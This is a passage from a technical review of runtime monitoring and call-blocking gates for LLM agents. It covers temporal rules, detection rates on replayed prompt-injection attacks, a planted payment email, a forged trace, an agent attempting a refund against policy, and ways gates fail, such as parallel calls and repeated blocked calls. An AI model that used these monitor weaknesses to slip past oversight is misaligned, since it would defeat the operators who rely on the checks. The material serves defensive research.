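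The gains on unfamiliar procedures and tool names suggest the model learned more than a list of sequences, though each of those tests had only 39 tasks. The comparison is with the untrained model, so it doesn't separate the effect of the compliance score from that of the other half of the reward. Accuracy stayed at 0% on one kind of task, which had branches inside nested loops.

### Five general rules on recorded attacks

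The refund rules are specific to one shop. The five general rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested, which require an approval before a risky action, all have the form

□ ∀*a*. (risky(*a*) → ◆approved(*a*))

The risky actions were deleting or cancelling something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, and operating a device or changing its settings. The researchers ran the rules over existing recordings of agents:

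| Recordings | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks in AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| Harmless runs in AgentDojo | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |
| Attack chains in STAC | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| Unsafe records in R-Judge | 71 of 301 | 23.6% |
| Safe records in R-Judge | 44 of 270 | 16.3% |

The AgentDojo figures come from replaying old GPT-4o runs, so they don't show how often attacks succeed against current agents. Results also varied between models. Across the 22 sets of undefended runs that AgentDojo supplies, the rules flagged 48% to 92% of successful attacks and 17% to 35% of harmless runs.

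Four monitoring programs, including one with a machine-checked proof of its algorithm, flagged the same 347 of 483 STAC chains (71.8%). This agreement is good evidence that the software applies the rules correctly, but not that the rules are good. The other 136 chains end in actions outside the five classes, such as calendar changes. STAC contains no harmless runs, so it can't be used to measure the false alarm rate.

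Because the recordings contain almost no approvals, the rules mostly detect risky actions, which also occur in ordinary tasks. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that a benign firing rate of 29.3% might be acceptable for selecting runs for human review, but not for blocking an agent.

#### Requiring a known payee

A more specific rule did better. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs in which an agent reads the inbox, retrieves past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the agent pays a supplier whose account number appears among the past transactions. In the other, an attacker planted a payment request in an email, and the account number appears only in that email. Both runs make the same calls in the same order, so no rule about call order can distinguish them.

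The researchers therefore wrote a rule that flags a transfer only if the payee hasn't already appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data:

□ ∀*p*. (transfer(*p*) → ◆known_payee(*p*))

They wrote a similar rule for emails in AgentDojo's office tasks, where the recipient has to appear in an earlier directory or calendar entry.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
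|---|---|---|
| Banking: any transfer without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking: transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office: any export without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The payee rule removes nearly half of the false alarms in banking but misses about one more attack in eleven. It can't remove every false alarm, because people sometimes have good reason to pay somebody new.

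The payee rule flagged 6 of the harmless banking runs, down from 11 under the general rule, but there were only 25 such runs. To get firmer evidence, Kekatos and colleagues combined 700 harmless banking runs from many models, and the payee rule removed 75 alarms. It could not have added any, because it flags only a subset of what the general rule flags. The 700 runs repeat a small set of tasks, so they provide less evidence than 700 independent runs would. The improvement is probably real, but its size on other banking tasks is uncertain.

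Rules like this one depend on the trace being genuine, and an attacker may be able to forge part of it. Trusting only data returned by the agent's own lookups stopped the forgery the researchers tested.

### Harm that doesn't change the sequence

The rules performed much worse on R-Judge, where they flagged 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones. Most of the harm in that collection comes from what the agent wrote, such as private information, false claims or dangerous advice. The refund agent could do similar harm while following L P C R E, for example by sending an email that promises the refund by the wrong date.

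More specific rules can catch some of these cases. In one R-Judge record, an agent gives a dog-walker permanent access to a smart lock without the owner's consent. The five general rules missed it, but a rule requiring consent before permanent access caught it. Kekatos and colleagues wrote that rule for this record, so the example shows that a rule can express this requirement, but it doesn't show how many unsafe records a developer would catch with rules written in advance.

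No rule about actions will determine whether a paragraph of medical advice is sound. That requires somebody, or another model, to read it.

### Language models as judges

Developers often give a trace to a language model and ask it whether the agent followed the rules. They don't have to write the rules as formulas, but the model may miss violations that depend on events far apart in the trace.

In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) used artificial traces to test how well language models check rules. Each step described something simple, such as a red oval beside a deer, and the models had to decide whether one event occurred after another. Smaller models began to make more mistakes when the events were about ten steps apart, and did little better than chance at longer gaps. The strongest models could handle gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but they too were less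 accurate with a more complicated rule. Accuracy also fell as the number of rules rose from one to 20 and as each step contained more details.

The models had no external tools in these tests. A judge that can write and run a short program might do much better, since counting refunds or comparing two positions is easy in code. The program would then do the temporal reasoning, though, and the model would decide what to check.

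In AgentLTL's evaluation, Elkoussy and Perez gave a language-model judge traces from the software questions and asked whether the tool results supported every claim in the answer. The judge and the formal check agreed on 77.6% of traces, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09 because both rejected most answers. The judge accepted 6.4% of answers and the check 20.9%.

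Elkoussy and Perez take this to mean that the judge required everything the check did and more, but their figures don't support that. If it did, every answer the judge accepted would also have passed the check, and the reported agreement implies that only about four in ten did. The check might have rejected some supported answers because it compares names and paths literally, or the judge might have accepted some unsupported ones. The comparison can't show which explanation is right.

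### Combining labels from a model with logic

Alamdari and colleagues propose having a language model label what happened in each step and a program check the order of the labels against the rules. For the refund agent, the model would decide whether a message confirms a refund of order 1042, and the program would check whether the confirmation came before the payment.

Their method, called TRAC, rewrites each rule after every event so that it contains only what the rest of the run still has to satisfy. The email rule changes like this during the run L P C R E:

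| After event | What the rest of the run must satisfy |
|---|---|
| L, P, C | □(R → ◇E) |
| R | ◇E ∧ □(R → ◇E) |
| E | □(R → ◇E) |

After a refund, TRAC adds the requirement that an email must eventually follow, written ◇E, and removes it when the email is sent. If ◇E is still outstanding when the run ends, the agent has broken the rule. TRAC also stores the events that changed the formula, so an engineer can see which refund had no email.

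The researchers compared this method with language-model judges on recorded runs from three simulated settings: delivering packages by truck, cooking a meal and doing a science experiment. TRAC with a language model as labeller found violations more accurately than any of the judges. Even with small labelling models, it did better than the largest models acting as judges, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model. Giving the judges a correct list of what had happened at each step didn't reliably help them. This suggests that their main difficulty was reasoning about the order of events, not recognising the events.

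The test favours TRAC in one respect. The researchers determined the correct answers by running the same monitor with perfect labels, which assumes that every formula expressed its rule correctly. If a formula had misstated a rule, TRAC would have repeated the mistake and been marked correct, while a judge that understood the plain-language rule would have been marked wrong.

TRAC's guarantee also depends on the labels. Alamdari and colleagues prove that every reported violation is real if the labelling is perfect, but a language model will sometimes mislabel events. If it labels 98% of events correctly and its errors are independent, a five-event run has a 90% chance of containing no labelling errors. For a 50-event run, the chance is 36%, though many of those errors won't affect any rule.

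Systematic labelling errors are more dangerous. Suppose the twelve customers who were never asked about their refund all began with "please refund me", and the model labels that sentence as a confirmation. The program will then report that all twelve runs followed the confirmation rule. Checking a sample of labels by hand can reveal such errors, and is much easier than checking a judge's opinion of an entire run.

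## Checking tool calls before they take effect

A check on finished runs can find the twelve refunds that had no confirmation, but by then the shop has already paid them. To prevent the payments, the harness has to check each refund call before executing it. A gate holds each proposed call, compares it with the rules and the run so far, and then releases or refuses it.

### Verdicts on an unfinished run

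While a run is in progress, a rule has one of three verdicts. It is violated if no possible continuation could satisfy it, satisfied if every possible continuation would, and undecided otherwise. Ending the run immediately counts as one of the continuations. The verdicts on the run L P R E develop like this:

| Run so far | Confirmation rule | One-refund rule | Email rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | undecided | undecided | undecided |
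| L P | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| L P, with R proposed | violated if R goes ahead | undecided | undecided |
| L P R E | violated | undecided | undecided |
| L P R E, run ended | violated | satisfied | satisfied |

The agent can ask the customer for confirmation at any time before it proposes the refund. After that, any confirmation would come too late. A gate can therefore refuse the refund when the agent proposes it, which is as soon as the violation is certain.

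The email rule can't be refuted in this way, because until the run ends the email could always be the next call.

A gate also has to allow calls while rules are still undecided. The one-refund rule stays undecided until a correct run ends, because a second refund could always follow. A gate that required the rule to be satisfied first would block every call.

### Rules that a gate can enforce

Researchers in runtime verification usually call a rule monitorable if every unfinished execution could continue in a way that settles whether the rule is met. The email rule would not be monitorable for a program that runs forever. All three refund rules are monitorable for an agent because its run ends, but a verdict at the end of the run comes too late to stop a call.

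Enforcing a rule requires an earlier verdict. Elkoussy and Perez call a rule κ enforceable if some beginning of a run, *u*, already guarantees a violation whatever continuation *v* follows:

∃*u* ∀*v*: *uv* ⊭ κ

The symbol ⊭ means "does not satisfy", and *u* is called a bad prefix. L P R is a bad prefix for the confirmation rule, and L P C R R is one for the one-refund rule. The email rule has no bad prefix, so AgentLTL checks such rules only after the run.

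This definition is too broad. If the shop combined its confirmation and email rules, the new rule would count as enforceable because L P R is a bad prefix, but a gate still couldn't catch a missing email. A stricter definition requires every violation to have a bad prefix, and rules that meet it are called safety rules.

The second problem concerns deadlines. Suppose an email must follow within an hour of the refund. After an hour without one, the violation is certain, so the rule has a bad prefix. But the violation happened because time passed, so there was no tool call for the gate to block, and blocking the agent's next call won't send the email.

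A gate can partly enforce the email rule if ending the run is itself a call. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) blocks the call that ends a run while the agent has an unfulfilled duty, and reminds the agent of what remains. It stops blocking after a preset number of calls, which is sensible because an agent can't send an email while the mail service is down.

Checking each rule separately can also miss a violation that has already become unavoidable. Suppose the shop adds a rule that the agent may not email a customer after closing the case. An agent that issues a refund and closes the case before sending the email has broken neither rule yet, but it can no longer satisfy both. MENTOR analyses all its rules together, so it can stop the agent from closing the case.

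### Attempts and effects

When a gate blocks a refund, the agent has attempted the refund but the attempt has had no effect. Ferrando points out that a monitor for attempts can give the wrong answer about effects, and vice versa. Suppose the refund agent skips the confirmation, a gate refuses the refund, and the agent then gets the confirmation and tries the refund again. The table shows this run under two gate designs. The first blocks every call once its monitor has found a violation. The second checks only whether the current call is allowed, given what has actually happened.

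| Proposed call | Gate that stays in violation | Gate that checks the current call | Completed, with the second gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | allow | allow | L |
| Check policy | allow | allow | L P |
| Issue refund | block | block | L P |
| Ask customer | block | allow | L P C |
| Issue refund | block | allow | L P C R |
| Send email | block | allow | L P C R E |

The first gate blocks the valid refund and even the confirmation question that would have made it valid. Its monitor is correct that the agent once attempted an unconfirmed refund, even though the call was blocked. The mistake is using that verdict to decide whether to allow later calls.

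Ferrando's definition avoids this. Let *u* be the sequence of completed effects, *x* the proposed call, and Safe the set of sequences that break no rule. The gate allows *x* only if

*ux* ∈ Safe

At the first refund attempt, *ux* is L P R, which is not in Safe, and at the second it is L P C R, which is in Safe. The definition also keeps the gate from misapplying the one-refund rule, because a gate that counted blocked attempts would count the valid refund as the second and block it.

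Resetting the monitor after each refusal is a poor solution because it also erases history that later decisions need. Suppose the agent has refunded an order and the gate refuses a second refund. After a reset, the monitor has no record of the first refund. If the agent checks the policy and obtains confirmation again, the gate will let it refund the order twice.

The record of attempts is still useful to engineers. If a gate refuses an unconfirmed refund in 12% of runs, no customer has received a payment they didn't agree to, but the agent has a fault worth fixing. Ferrando therefore keeps refused calls in the audit history but not in the sequence of completed effects.

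A refund call that times out may or may not belong in *u*, so the gate has to check the payment record before it allows another refund.

### Four conditions for prevention

Ferrando proves that a gate keeps every completed sequence within Safe if four conditions hold:

1. Every effect passes through a gate.
2. Checks and effects happen one at a time, so the gate always checks a call against what has actually been completed.
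3. The gate rejects every call that would take the run outside Safe, and the call waits for its decision.
4. A rejection, or a failure of the gate itself, reliably blocks the call.

The proof is by induction. The empty sequence is safe. If the sequence so far is safe, blocking the next call leaves it unchanged and releasing the call extends it to another safe sequence, so it can never become unsafe.

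Most of the practical difficulty is in meeting the conditions. The first condition fails if a shop puts a gate on its refund tool but staff or another program can also issue refunds. The second fails if the harness runs calls in parallel. For example, the model may propose two refunds of the same order at once. If the gate checks both before either completes, each looks like the first refund and the gate releases both. The gate has to finish the first refund, or at least reserve it, before checking the second.

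The third condition requires correct rules and labels. A gate that accepts "please refund me" as a confirmation will release refunds that the shop wanted to stop. The fourth requires the developer to decide what happens when a monitor crashes or takes too long. Releasing the call keeps the service running but without any guarantee, while blocking it may delay valid refunds during an outage.

Ferrando tested an implementation called AgenticRV on an agent that handles computer incidents. One monitor required a recent approval and a recent backup before a repair, and the other checked the destination and contents of reports. A script proposed 34 tool calls, six of them unsafe. All six unsafe calls went ahead without monitors, two with either monitor alone, and none with both. No configuration blocked any of the 28 safe calls.

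Another test required each report to have an approval for its own incident. With complete information, the gate made the right decision on all eight reports. When Ferrando removed the incident's identifier from the monitor's input, the gate let through one unsafe report whose approval was for a different incident. When he removed the approvals, the gate blocked both legitimate reports. A script chose the calls in these tests, so they show that the software enforces its rules but don't measure how often a language model would break them.

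### Gates in systems with several agents

Checking one call at a time is harder when several agents work in parallel, because information about an event takes time to reach the other agents. In *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, Bollig (2026) has each agent check its decisions against the events it could have known about.

In his example, a team of agents reviews software changes. A testing agent reports that a change has passed its tests. It later finds a failure and sends a second message, but another agent has to decide whether to merge the change before that message arrives. A monitor reading a central log, sorted by when messages were sent, would see the failure listed before the decision and block the merge, even though the merging agent could not have known about the failure.

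Bollig's rules therefore refer only to an agent's causal past, which consists of its own earlier events and any events that could have influenced it through messages. The part of the merge rule about tests is

@TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S (status = passed))

The operator S means "since". The formula is true if the tests had passed and had not failed or restarted since, as of the testing agent's latest event that the merging agent could know about. Another condition checks that the result is for the same version of the change.

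To evaluate such rules, each agent keeps a count of the events it knows about from every other agent, together with the latest truth value of each part of each rule. It attaches this information to its messages, and the receiver keeps the newer entries. With four agents and rules that have 20 parts in total, each agent stores about 100 truth values, four counters and copies of a few variables. Bollig proves that the answer each agent computes locally matches the formal meaning of the rule and has checked the main proof by computer.

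A decision that is correct given the available information can still have a bad result. Suppose one agent talks to customers and another issues refunds. A customer confirms a refund and then withdraws the confirmation, but the withdrawal hasn't reached the payment agent when it decides, so the gate allows the refund. To prevent this, the payment agent would have to ask for the current status and keep it from changing until the refund was complete. This is Ferrando's second condition again, and it requires an extra exchange of messages before every payment.

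### Rules for single calls and for sequences

The simplest gates mainly check the proposed call. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduces a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For the refund agent, the trigger could be a refund, the condition an amount over €100, and the response a request for the user's confirmation. Such rules are easy to read, and an amount limit can be checked without information about earlier calls, although the confirmation rule does need that information.

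Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C for rules about sequences of calls. It intervenes while the model is still writing the call:

1. The model writes the name of a tool and then its arguments, and Agent-C checks that each argument has the right type.
2. When the call is complete, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into a logical formula.
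3. A solver, a program that determines whether a formula can be true, checks whether the call complies.
4. If it doesn't, Agent-C discards the call and has the model write another one.

Agent-C needs the probabilities of every possible next token to go back to an earlier point in the text, but companies that host closed models don't give customers these probabilities. For these models, Agent-C discards the whole response and sends the full prompt again. If the model runs out of attempts, Agent-C adds an error message to the conversation so that the failure can inform the next attempt.

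Agent-C can also query the shop's database during a check. One policy in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, allows a refund only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. When a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to PayPal, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted it, even though the policy was in its prompt. The earlier tool calls may not show how the customer paid, so a check on the trace alone could miss the violation. Agent-C looked up the payment method and blocked the refund.

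Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether an agent's output follows a policy. Conformance below is the average for agents that use open-weight models, and completed tasks are those that Qwen3-32B finished on the retail benchmark without breaking the policy:

| Guard | Conformance | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 25.5% |
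| DynaGuard | 73.8% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec | 82.3% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

Agent-C never releases a call that breaks its specification, so its 100% conformance is guaranteed by design, and the share of completed tasks is more informative. DynaGuard nearly doubled conformance, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks with it as with no guard.

The gains were smaller with stronger models. Agent-C raised the share of tasks completed from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5, both 2025 models. A task counts as completed only if the agent followed the policy, so part of the gain may come from tasks the agent would otherwise have finished by breaking the policy.

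### Telling the agent what to do next

An agent that receives only a refusal may propose the same call again. Anand and colleagues found that agents under other guards often kept repeating blocked calls. MENTOR therefore accompanies each refusal with a quote of the rule that the call would have broken and suggests a call that would help, such as asking the customer before issuing the refund.

MENTOR uses a language model to translate a written manual into temporal rules and constraints on tool arguments. A second model writes test runs and labels them as compliant or not, and the two models revise the rules until the rules agree with the labels. A program then turns the temporal rules into a graph that marks which tools are unsafe at each point and which bring the agent closer to fulfilling its duties. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the two models doesn't prove that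 the rules match the manual.

If a model's token probabilities are available, MENTOR can also change them as the model writes. It sets the probability of tokens that lead only to unsafe tools to zero and raises the probability of tokens that lead to a helpful tool. Suppose that after the policy check the refund agent would issue the refund with probability 0.7, ask the customer with probability 0.2 and look up the order again with probability 0.1. Setting the refund's probability to zero and rescaling the other two gives 0.67 for asking the customer and 0.33 for looking up the order. If MENTOR also adds 0.3 to the probability of asking the customer before rescaling, that probability becomes 0.83. The boost grows each time the agent delays the helpful call.

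These are the pass^5 scores (success in all five runs of a task) on AgentOrca, a benchmark of tasks governed by written procedures:

| Model | Bank: no guard | Bank: advice | Bank: advice and masking | Healthcare: no guard | Healthcare: advice | Healthcare: advice and masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0% | 76% | 43% | 0% | 85% | 59% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 80% | 63% | 23% | 92% | 79% |
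| Qwen3.6 | 82% | 90% | 84% | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 | 33% | 80% | 67% | 15% | 82% | 74% |

Advice alone did better than advice with masking for every model in both subjects, including Llama 3.1, the weakest model. There were only 39 to 57 tasks per subject, though, so differences of a few points could easily be chance. On another benchmark, MANTRA, advice sometimes failed to help Llama 3.1, while masking raised its success rate from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%. It isn't clear from these results when masking is worth adding.

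Advice also helped closed models on MANTRA. GPT-5.4 mini rose from 34% to 61% on airline tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 23% to 26% on retail tasks, a change well within the margin of error.

MENTOR checks only tool calls, and Anand and colleagues say it isn't suitable for tasks that require interaction with people. A refund agent that gets confirmations in chat would need another way to turn the customer's reply into an event the gate can use.

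### Predicting a violation

A self-driving car needs to act before a collision is certain. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) estimates the risk of a violation in advance. It describes each moment of a recorded run by a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen, and counts how often one combination follows another. These counts are used to build a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. In the paper's kitchen example, 31 of 184 transitions from "stove off, robot in kitchen" led to the stove being on, or about 17%.

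During a new run, ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability that the run will remain safe, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold. In simulated driving, it warned up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that produced no false alarms, and up to 38.66 seconds ahead at stricter thresholds. Typical warnings may have been much shorter. For household robots, re-prompting the agent cut unsafe behaviour by 65% and preserved 80% of the tasks that the unmonitored agent completed. Halting the agent cut it by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than with re-prompting.

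Prediction is less useful for the refund agent's confirmation rule. In the refund log, 80 runs reach a state where the agent has checked the policy but has not yet obtained confirmation or issued a refund. In 12 of them, the agent goes straight to the refund, so the estimated probability that it will follow the rule is 68/80, or 85%. With a threshold of 87%, the monitor would intervene in all 80 runs, although the agent would have asked the customer in 68 of them anyway. A gate that waits for the refund call would intervene in only the other 12. Waiting is safe here because the harness can hold a refund indefinitely, which is not possible with a car that has already entered a junction.

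Prediction makes more sense for the email rule, because an agent breaks it by not sending an email, which leaves no call to block. If agents often fail to send the email after a long conversation, a monitor could remind them in time.

Alamdari and colleagues add a predictor to their monitoring method TRAC, along with a component that can change the agent's input or replace its output when a violation seems likely. They report that this significantly reduces violations and largely preserves task performance. Some of their predictors rely on sampling, which an engineer could apply to the refund agent by having the model generate 20 possible continuations after each step and counting how many skip the confirmation. If the true probability of skipping it is 15%, there is still a 4% chance that none of the 20 will. Generating so many continuations would also multiply the cost of the run.

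### The cost of checking

The check itself usually takes little time compared with a call to a language model. Interpreting text and having the model try again take longer.

| System | Cost | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Ferrando's AgenticRV | One monitor adds 0.28 ms to a tool call, and eight add 0.87 ms | Excludes the time a monitor needs to evaluate a real rule |
| Wang and Wei's ProbGuard | Under 50 ms for household robots and about 100 ms for driving | Excludes the offline work of learning the chain |
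| Anand and colleagues' MENTOR | 0.3 to 1.2 US cents per MANTRA task to label text with GPT-4.1 | Excludes the one-time translation of the manual |
| Kamath and colleagues' Agent-C | With a closed model, each retry sends the full prompt again | The cost rises with the length of the conversation |

These figures come from different tasks and computers, so they don't show which system is fastest. For a refund, even a 100-millisecond delay would matter little compared with the time the customer takes to reply, and wrongly blocking the refund would harm the shop much more than that delay.

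### How early the rules fire

Kekatos and colleagues measured how much warning their five general rules would have given. They replayed 1,931 successful attacks from AgentDojo and all 483 attack chains from STAC, and compared the first alert in each run with the final harmful call:

| First alert | AgentDojo | STAC |
|---|---|---|
| Before the final harmful call | 1,012 (52.4%) | 57 (11.8%) |
| Only at that call | 342 (17.7%) | 297 (61.5%) |
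| Never | 577 (29.9%) | 129 (26.7%) |

Early alerts in AgentDojo typically came one tool call ahead, with a mean of 2.19 calls and a maximum of 13. STAC alerts mostly came at the final call because it is the only harmful one in each chain.

A gate can block a harmful call even if the alert comes only at that call, because the call hasn't executed yet. A person watching a live trace would need an earlier alert, unless the harness held the call until that person approved it. The rules that raise these alerts also fire on 29.3% of harmless runs, so an early alert in an attacked run may concern an ordinary step of the user's own task.

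### Why replaying old runs can't predict live results

A replay can show where a gate would have intervened, but not what the agent would have done next. In the twelve refund runs without a confirmation, everything after the refund call happened because the payment went through. If a gate had blocked the call, the agent might have asked the customer and completed a proper refund, repeated the call until it reached its step limit, or told the customer that no refund was possible. All three responses begin with the same L P R, so the recording can't show which is most likely.

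For the same reason, a benign firing rate of 29.3% doesn't mean that a gate would ruin 29.3% of harmless tasks. Some agents would obtain the missing approval and finish. An alert on an attack also doesn't prove that the gate would have prevented the harm, because the agent would have continued after the refusal. Kekatos and colleagues limit their claims to detection and leave the agent's reaction to future work.

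Live tests show how much that reaction matters. Elkoussy and Perez ran seven models on their procedural tasks, 360 times per model in each of three settings. In the baseline, the agent worked without a gate. In "block-and-warn", a gate refused calls that broke a rule and told the agent why. In "soft-block", the gate also refused such calls, but it ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule. The table shows average compliance, the weighted share of rules that a run kept:

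| Model | No gate | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models. Compliance fell for the other two, Qwen3-Next-80B and Qwen3.5-397B, which had the highest compliance without a gate. The share of correct answers rose by only about two percentage points on average.

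Elkoussy and Perez write that soft-block was the worst setting for four of the seven models, but their figures show this for only three: Qwen3-Next-80B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6. They attribute soft-block's poor results to ending the run, which prevents the agent from recovering. The results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash fit this explanation well, since its compliance rose by 0.27 when it could correct its mistakes and fell by 0.07 when repeated mistakes ended the run.

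Block-and-warn advises the agent rather than strictly preventing calls. If the agent immediately repeats the identical call that the gate just refused, the gate treats it as a deliberate decision and lets it through. The agents rarely did this, but the design doesn't meet Ferrando's third condition and would be unsuitable for preventing unconfirmed refunds. The tools in the test also did only simple arithmetic, so no mistake had lasting consequences.

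With real tools, ending a run can itself cause harm. Suppose the refund agent has paid a customer and then tries to pay again. If the gate ends the run, it prevents the double payment, but the customer never receives the email and the agent breaks a rule it would otherwise have followed. Refusing only the second refund would let the agent finish. A transfer between two accounts is harder to handle, because stopping between the withdrawal and the deposit leaves the money in neither account. For each action, the developer has to decide in advance whether the harness should refuse the call, undo earlier steps or pass the case to a person.

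## Showing traces and alerts to people

A gate can settle clear cases automatically, but a person has to judge the unclear ones and investigate finished runs that broke a rule. The share of alerts that are false strongly affects how many faults that person catches.

### The arithmetic of alerts

Kekatos and colleagues tested five general rules on recorded attacks. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs. Suppose a company applies them to 10,000 runs, of which 100 are harmful (an assumed rate of 1%).

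| | Harmful runs | Harmless runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 70 | 2,901 | 2,971 |
| No alert | 30 | 6,999 | 7,029 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 70 of the 2,971 alerts (about 2.4%) are real. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each alert, checking them all takes 99 hours, or about 85 minutes per harmful run found.

With *h* for the share of runs that are harmful, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the benign firing rate, the share of alerts that are real is

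*dh* / (*dh* + *f*(1 − *h*))

The share of alerts that are real depends strongly on *h*. It would be 21% if 10% of runs were harmful, but only 0.24% if 0.1% were. Better detection would help little, because catching all 100 harmful runs while still firing on 29.3% of the others would raise the share only from 2.4% to 3.3%. With detection unchanged, the company would have to cut that 29.3% to about 0.7% to make half the alerts real.

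The refund agent's three rules flag exactly the fourteen faulty runs in the log, so every alert is real. But if live runs resembled the test runs, 10,000 of them would produce about 1,400 alerts. An engineer should then fix the agent rather than hire people to review the alerts.

### How people respond to false alarms

People who receive many false alarms stop responding to some of the real ones. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton measured this in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995). Students worked on a demanding task while alarms sounded, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true, depending on the condition. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, answering roughly a quarter of all alarms when a quarter were true. The others responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none.

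Reviewers who did the same with the 2,971 alerts would open about 70 of them. If they chose at random, they would find one or two of the harmful runs. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the experiment, whose least reliable alarms were right ten times as often as these alerts. Reviewers who can see what triggered an alert should also do better than chance. Still, a company can't assume that its reviewers will give the last alert of the day the same attention as the first.

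### Watching a system that usually works

Rare faults are hard to watch for, even without false alarms. In Norman Mackworth's 1948 study, *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search*, people watched a pointer move round a clock face for two hours. The pointer advanced one step each second, and they had to report the occasional jumps of two steps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

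Automation complacency means checking a system too little because it usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied it in *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"* (1993). Participants steered and managed fuel in a flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. They caught about 33% of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. People who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all of them, which suggests that the competing tasks contributed heavily to the misses.

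People can also show automation bias, either by following a machine's advice against better evidence or by overlooking a problem because the machine didn't flag it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without an automated aid in a simulated flight task. When the aid failed to announce an event, people using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people without an aid on the same events. When the aid gave wrong advice, participants followed it in about 65% of cases, even though other instruments contradicted it and the researchers had told them those instruments were always right.

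Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system. When the system failed, people who had left all the decisions to it had lower situation awareness and took longer to decide for themselves. Awareness fell less when people kept part of the decision.

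These experiments resemble the supervision of agents in some ways and not in others:

| Condition in the experiments | Watching an agent live | Reviewing finished runs |
|---|---|---|
| Faults are rare | Usually the same | The same, unless reviewers see only good alerts |
| The sign of a fault soon disappears | The run moves on, unless the harness holds the call | The trace stays, and the reviewer can reread it |
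| The person has other work | Usually the same | The company can set time aside |
| A reliable instrument shows the truth | Only if the screen includes something like the payment record | The same |
| The person knows what a fault looks like | Often not | Often not |

The last two rows suggest that judging an agent may be harder than judging a gauge. Mackworth's watchers knew exactly what a double jump was, but a reviewer may have to decide whether "sounds good" refers to the right order. The reviewer can take time over this, though, because a harness can hold a refund until they decide.

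*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. In the study, 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code was correct, in some it failed a visible check, and in others it contained a defect that passed every check. Participants readily found the faults when a check failed, but they often missed the defects that passed every check and felt confident anyway. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others produced evidence of it but misread it. The twelve refunds without a confirmation also show no visible failure, because every call succeeds and the customer gets the money.

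Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem is self-reinforcing. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" from 1983, the idea that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. They propose deliberate pauses, rotation between reviewers and regular practice at the underlying task, but theirs is a position paper and doesn't test these measures. For the refund agent, regular practice could mean that reviewers handle some refunds from start to finish themselves.

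### Do better displays help?

A reviewer who opens an alert has to read a trace, and raw traces are long. Several teams have built clearer displays and tested them on small groups.

Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result in *From Watching to Steering*. Their system, VibeTrace, draws a coding agent's run as a diagram, with failed actions in red and details on request. The researchers wrote a multiple-choice question about each of ten traces from real sessions, such as where an error occurred or what caused it. Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered five questions with VibeTrace and five with the ordinary text log of OpenCode, the agent VibeTrace is built on. With VibeTrace they got 95% right and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the log.

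Those questions gave people something specific to look for. A reviewer of the refund agent may not know there is anything to find, and if the agent skips a confirmation, the trace contains no failed action to mark in red.

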